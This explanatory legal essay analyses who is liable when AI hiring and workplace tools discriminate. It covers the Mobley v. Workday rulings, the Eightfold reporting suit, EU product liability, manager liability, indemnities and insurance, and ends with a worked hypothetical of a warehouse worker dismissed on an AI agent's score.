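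The rulings are less useful if the bias comes from the software. Lord Wilson was concerned with people in the hierarchy above the worker, and the *Staub* test requires hostility and intent. The US Supreme Court even left open whether a co-worker's bias would be enough. Chang cites *Staub* for the idea that a biased input can still make an employer liable after a human approves it. That is right about causation, but a model that has learned to mark down career gaps has no motive for a court to attribute to the employer. The worker would normally have to prove disparate impact instead. Under the main federal discrimination statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a worker who wins on that basis can recover back pay but not damages for distress.

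British discrimination law makes it harder to attribute one person's bias to another person's decision. In *CLFIS (UK) Ltd v Reynolds* (2015), the Court of Appeal refused to combine one manager's innocent decision to dismiss with another person's bias to make the dismissal discriminatory. The worker has to complain about the biased report itself, so Ana's lawyer would need to find out who had entered what into the system, and might miss the time limit for a claim.

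### Can the vendor be the employer's legal agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through personnel software sold by Workday. According to his complaint, employers rejected every application. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let part of Mobley's case against Workday proceed. She explained in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that the federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Other federal courts had already held outside companies liable when employers handed them a traditional function such as hiring. Mobley alleged that employers had let Workday's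 tools recommend some applicants and reject others. If that was true, Workday was their legal agent and could itself be liable. The judge saw no reason to treat delegation to software differently from delegation to people in an office.

She also explained which vendors are not legal agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over forty, neither the maker of the spreadsheet nor the email provider that delivers the rejections takes part in the decision.

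At the hearing, the judge asked about a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge concluded that apparently nobody would be liable if vendors were not. Applicants could still sue the employer for disparate impact, but they would lose the damages that Title VII reserves for intentional discrimination.

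The judge dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday did not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had alleged at most that Workday knew about the effects of its tools.

### Who belongs in the case?

In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to invite other people to join the age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anybody, but the judge pointed out that its website advertised AI-driven job recommendations and that one of its tools rates an applicant's match as strong, good, fair or low.

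Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period. The case covers fewer people than that, because one person can send hundreds of applications and many employers had not switched on the AI tools. By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined.

Three rulings in 2026 went mostly against Workday.

- On 6 March, the judge held that job applicants may bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, as HR Dive (2026) reported, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite. She dismissed some claims under California law but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought that the ruling changed very little.
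- On 22 June, she accepted the rewritten California claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters, so the state's law can cover applicants elsewhere. She also held that the vendor's liability doesn't depend on the employer's. She relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own part in regulated activities.
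- In early July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the end of the case, according to Mealey's' *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

On 29 May, a magistrate judge held that Workday need not hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A vendor can therefore test its product for bias and keep the results from people who say the product harmed them.

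These were rulings on whether the claims could proceed, who could join and what evidence the two sides had to share. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### Workday's defence

Workday told ITPro (*'The claims in the suit are false'*) that its recruiting tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". It also said the tools look only at qualifications, not protected traits. That is a weak defense against a disparate impact claim, since a neutral criterion can still disadvantage a group.

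On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group of 15,000 and to refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability. In the filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also argues that each customer decides which features to switch on and each recruiter decides whom to reject, so a court would have to ask job by job whether Workday had acted as a legal agent. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages.

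Workday also compared the plaintiffs' accounts of different employers. The plaintiffs reported rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Rejection alone therefore proves little, but the features could still be harmful, since most applications fail everywhere and such accounts would not reveal a moderate bias. The missing age data seems to be the bigger problem for the plaintiffs. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

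### Chang's defence of the agent theory

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies when a statute is unclear. The ruling seemed to give Workday another argument, because the EEOC had supported Mobley's theory and many lawyers expected the theory to weaken without that deference.

Chang argues that the agent theory of liability never depended on deference to the EEOC. Congress didn't define "agent", and the Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992) that judges should give such undefined terms their settled common-law meaning. *Loper Bright* strengthens that approach by directing judges back to the statute's text. On a related question, Judge Lin found in the March 2026 ruling that the earlier decision on age claims had not depended on deference either.

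The common-law definition requires control, which is hard to show because employers can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can switch features off, audit the results, override them or cancel the contract. Workday's statement that its customers keep full control supports this argument.

Workday argued that it wasn't liable as its customers' agent, citing *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, a 1993 ruling in which a federal appeals court held that supervisors aren't personally liable as their employer's agents. Judge Lin distinguished that case partly because Workday's customers allegedly don't control its tools tightly. Plaintiffs therefore have to show that employers have enough control to make Workday their legal agent, but not so much that suing Workday becomes redundant. An employer that can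 switch a tool off but can't see how it works fits this description, though a higher court might find the distinction too fine.

Chang would decide which vendors are liable by how much weight their output carries. A vendor whose system rejects people before any recruiter sees them would be a legal agent, while one that supplies a searchable database would not. If a system only recommends, its vendor's liability depends on whether recruiters judge the recommendations for themselves or almost never override them. This test is sensible, but the same product could make its vendor one employer's legal agent and not another's, which helps Workday argue that a court can't judge thousands of employers together.

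Chang also cites California's 2025 regulations as support. They define an agent to include anyone who exercises an employer's traditional functions through an automated system, which is solid evidence about California law. Chang also counts the plaintiffs' complaint as independent support, but this is less convincing because the plaintiffs wrote it to win the case.

### Eightfold and hidden reports

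Discrimination claims need statistics that rejected applicants rarely have. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, relied on other laws when they sued Eightfold AI, which ranks candidates for large employers, in January 2026. Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* brings claims under that federal law and two California statutes. The federal law is best known for regulating credit reports, but it also covers reports that outside companies compile about job applicants. It gives applicants a right to see an unfavourable report and correct it.

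The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collects data from sources such as social media profiles and sells employers "hidden" reports (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). Some reports contain labels such as "team player" or "introvert" (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). If the plaintiffs are right, they can win without proving that the reports were biased or even wrong. Eightfold replied in April that it sells software that analyses information for employers' internal use, and is not a reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026).

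Whether a vendor counts as a reporting agency depends a lot on where its data comes from. A vendor that gathers facts about strangers from the internet looks like one, but the vendor at Ana's warehouse looks much less like one because it processes the employer's own scanner log.

### Defective software in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively hard to prove, a court can presume it.

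However, the directive compensates only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Its preamble excludes discrimination and purely financial loss as grounds for a claim. A worker who develops depression because of a defective scoring system could recover treatment costs and earnings lost through illness. A colleague who lost his job because of the same defect but did not become ill could recover nothing from the vendor under the directive. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault in other cases, including discrimination, but withdrew it in 2025.

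A dismissed worker in the EU may have a claim under the GDPR against a vendor that decided for itself how to use her data or departed from the employer's instructions.

### The manager who pressed "confirm"

Whether a manager is personally liable depends mainly on the country and the kind of claim. Under *Miller*, supervisors in the western United States aren't personally liable under Title VII or the age discrimination statute, and the California Supreme Court held the same for discrimination claims under state law in *Reno v. Baird* (1998). One reason the court gave in *Miller* was that an employer that has to pay damages will correct its managers.

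British managers are more exposed to personal liability. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employee who discriminates at work can be liable alongside the employer, but has a defence if they reasonably relied on the employer's assurance that the act was lawful. Individuals can also be liable under whistleblowing law. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal upheld an award of more than £1.7 million against two directors who were behind a whistleblower's dismissal. Unfair dismissal claims can be brought only against the employer.

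The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about blame as well as money. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the person nearest to an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. That person absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation. One accident she examined was the Air France crash of 2009, after which public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them poorly prepared.

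Ana's manager is in a similar position. The company would probably pay her damages, but it could also dismiss the manager for failing to check the file while keeping the 85 per cent threshold. Whether he could recover his own losses again depends on where he works. California employers must reimburse staff for losses they incur in doing their jobs. In England, the House of Lords allowed an employer to recover damages from its own careless driver in *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), though insurers later agreed not to pursue such claims in ordinary cases. An employer that wants honest reviewers should promise in writing to cover their losses unless they act in bad faith.

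### Contracts and insurance

A worker's lawsuit settles who must pay her, but the contract between the employer and the vendor may then shift the cost from one to the other. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Chang cites such clauses in response to the objection that liability would cripple software companies, and notes that staffing agencies have faced similar liability for decades. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, expects employers to remain likely targets and advises them to check their contract terms on bias testing, indemnities and audits.

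Indemnities often protect an employer less than it expects, because vendors usually cap them. Suppose the warehouse pays its vendor $200,000 a year, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If 30 workers win $40,000 each, the warehouse must cover $1 million of the $1.2 million total, even if the vendor caused all the harm.

Without a contract clause that shifts the cost, an American employer liable for discrimination may recover nothing from its AI vendor. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to let an employer that had underpaid women make the unions that negotiated the pay scales share the cost. A clause that shifts the whole cost may also fail. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that a property company couldn't pass the full cost of its breaches of disability and housing law to its architect, because the company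 would then have less reason to comply. A court could apply the same reasoning to an employer and its vendor.

Many employers also buy employment practices insurance, which typically covers claims for discrimination and wrongful dismissal but not unpaid wages. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from other business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

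If an employment liability policy contained wording that broad, the employer might not be covered even with a manager in charge. A company could satisfy California's SB 947 by having a person corroborate a dismissal, and its insurer could still refuse to pay because AI had produced the score behind it. An employer should ask its insurer about this in writing before an AI agent issues its first warning to a worker.

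### Ana's claims

Suppose Ana worked in California for $900 a week and had told the AI agent about her hand injury. Suppose also that the injury counts as a disability under state law. She is out of work for 20 weeks except for temporary jobs that pay her $2,500, so her dismissal costs her $15,500 (20 × $900 − $2,500). The AI agent had also recorded her short rests as unpaid breaks, which cost her six hours' pay, or another $135.

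The company is liable for the discrimination. It had the information about her hand, didn't discuss lighter work with her, and dismissed her for a score that the injury explained. She can claim the $15,500 and damages for distress.

The vendor's liability depends on which part of the system caused the harm. The company chose the 85 per cent threshold, and software that merely applied it would resemble Judge Lin's spreadsheet. But the vendor's system also set the target of 100 items, disregarded Ana's message and selected her for dismissal. Under *Raines*, a court could treat a vendor with at least five employees as the company's legal agent for those functions. The company would still have the duty to find her lighter work, because the vendor has no jobs to offer her.

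The company owes Ana the $135 in wages for her unpaid rests. She probably can't recover it from the vendor, because the California Supreme Court held in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019) that a worker couldn't sue her employer's payroll provider over unpaid wages. California does allow claims against owners, directors and senior managers who cause wage violations. That could include the operations director if he approved the setting, but not the manager who confirmed the dismissal.

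| Ana's loss | Company | Vendor | Manager who confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,500 in earnings after the dismissal | Liable for discrimination | Possibly liable as the company's legal agent | Not personally liable |
| Distress | Liable | Possibly liable for its own part | Not personally liable |
| $135 for unrecorded work | Liable without fault | Probably not liable | Not personally liable |

In Britain, Ana's injury probably would not last long enough to count as a disability, so she would be left with an unfair dismissal claim against the company.

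If the company and the vendor are both liable in California for Ana's lost earnings, she can collect the full $15,500 from either, though only once. The claim against the vendor would matter most if the company had gone bankrupt or its insurer had refused to pay.
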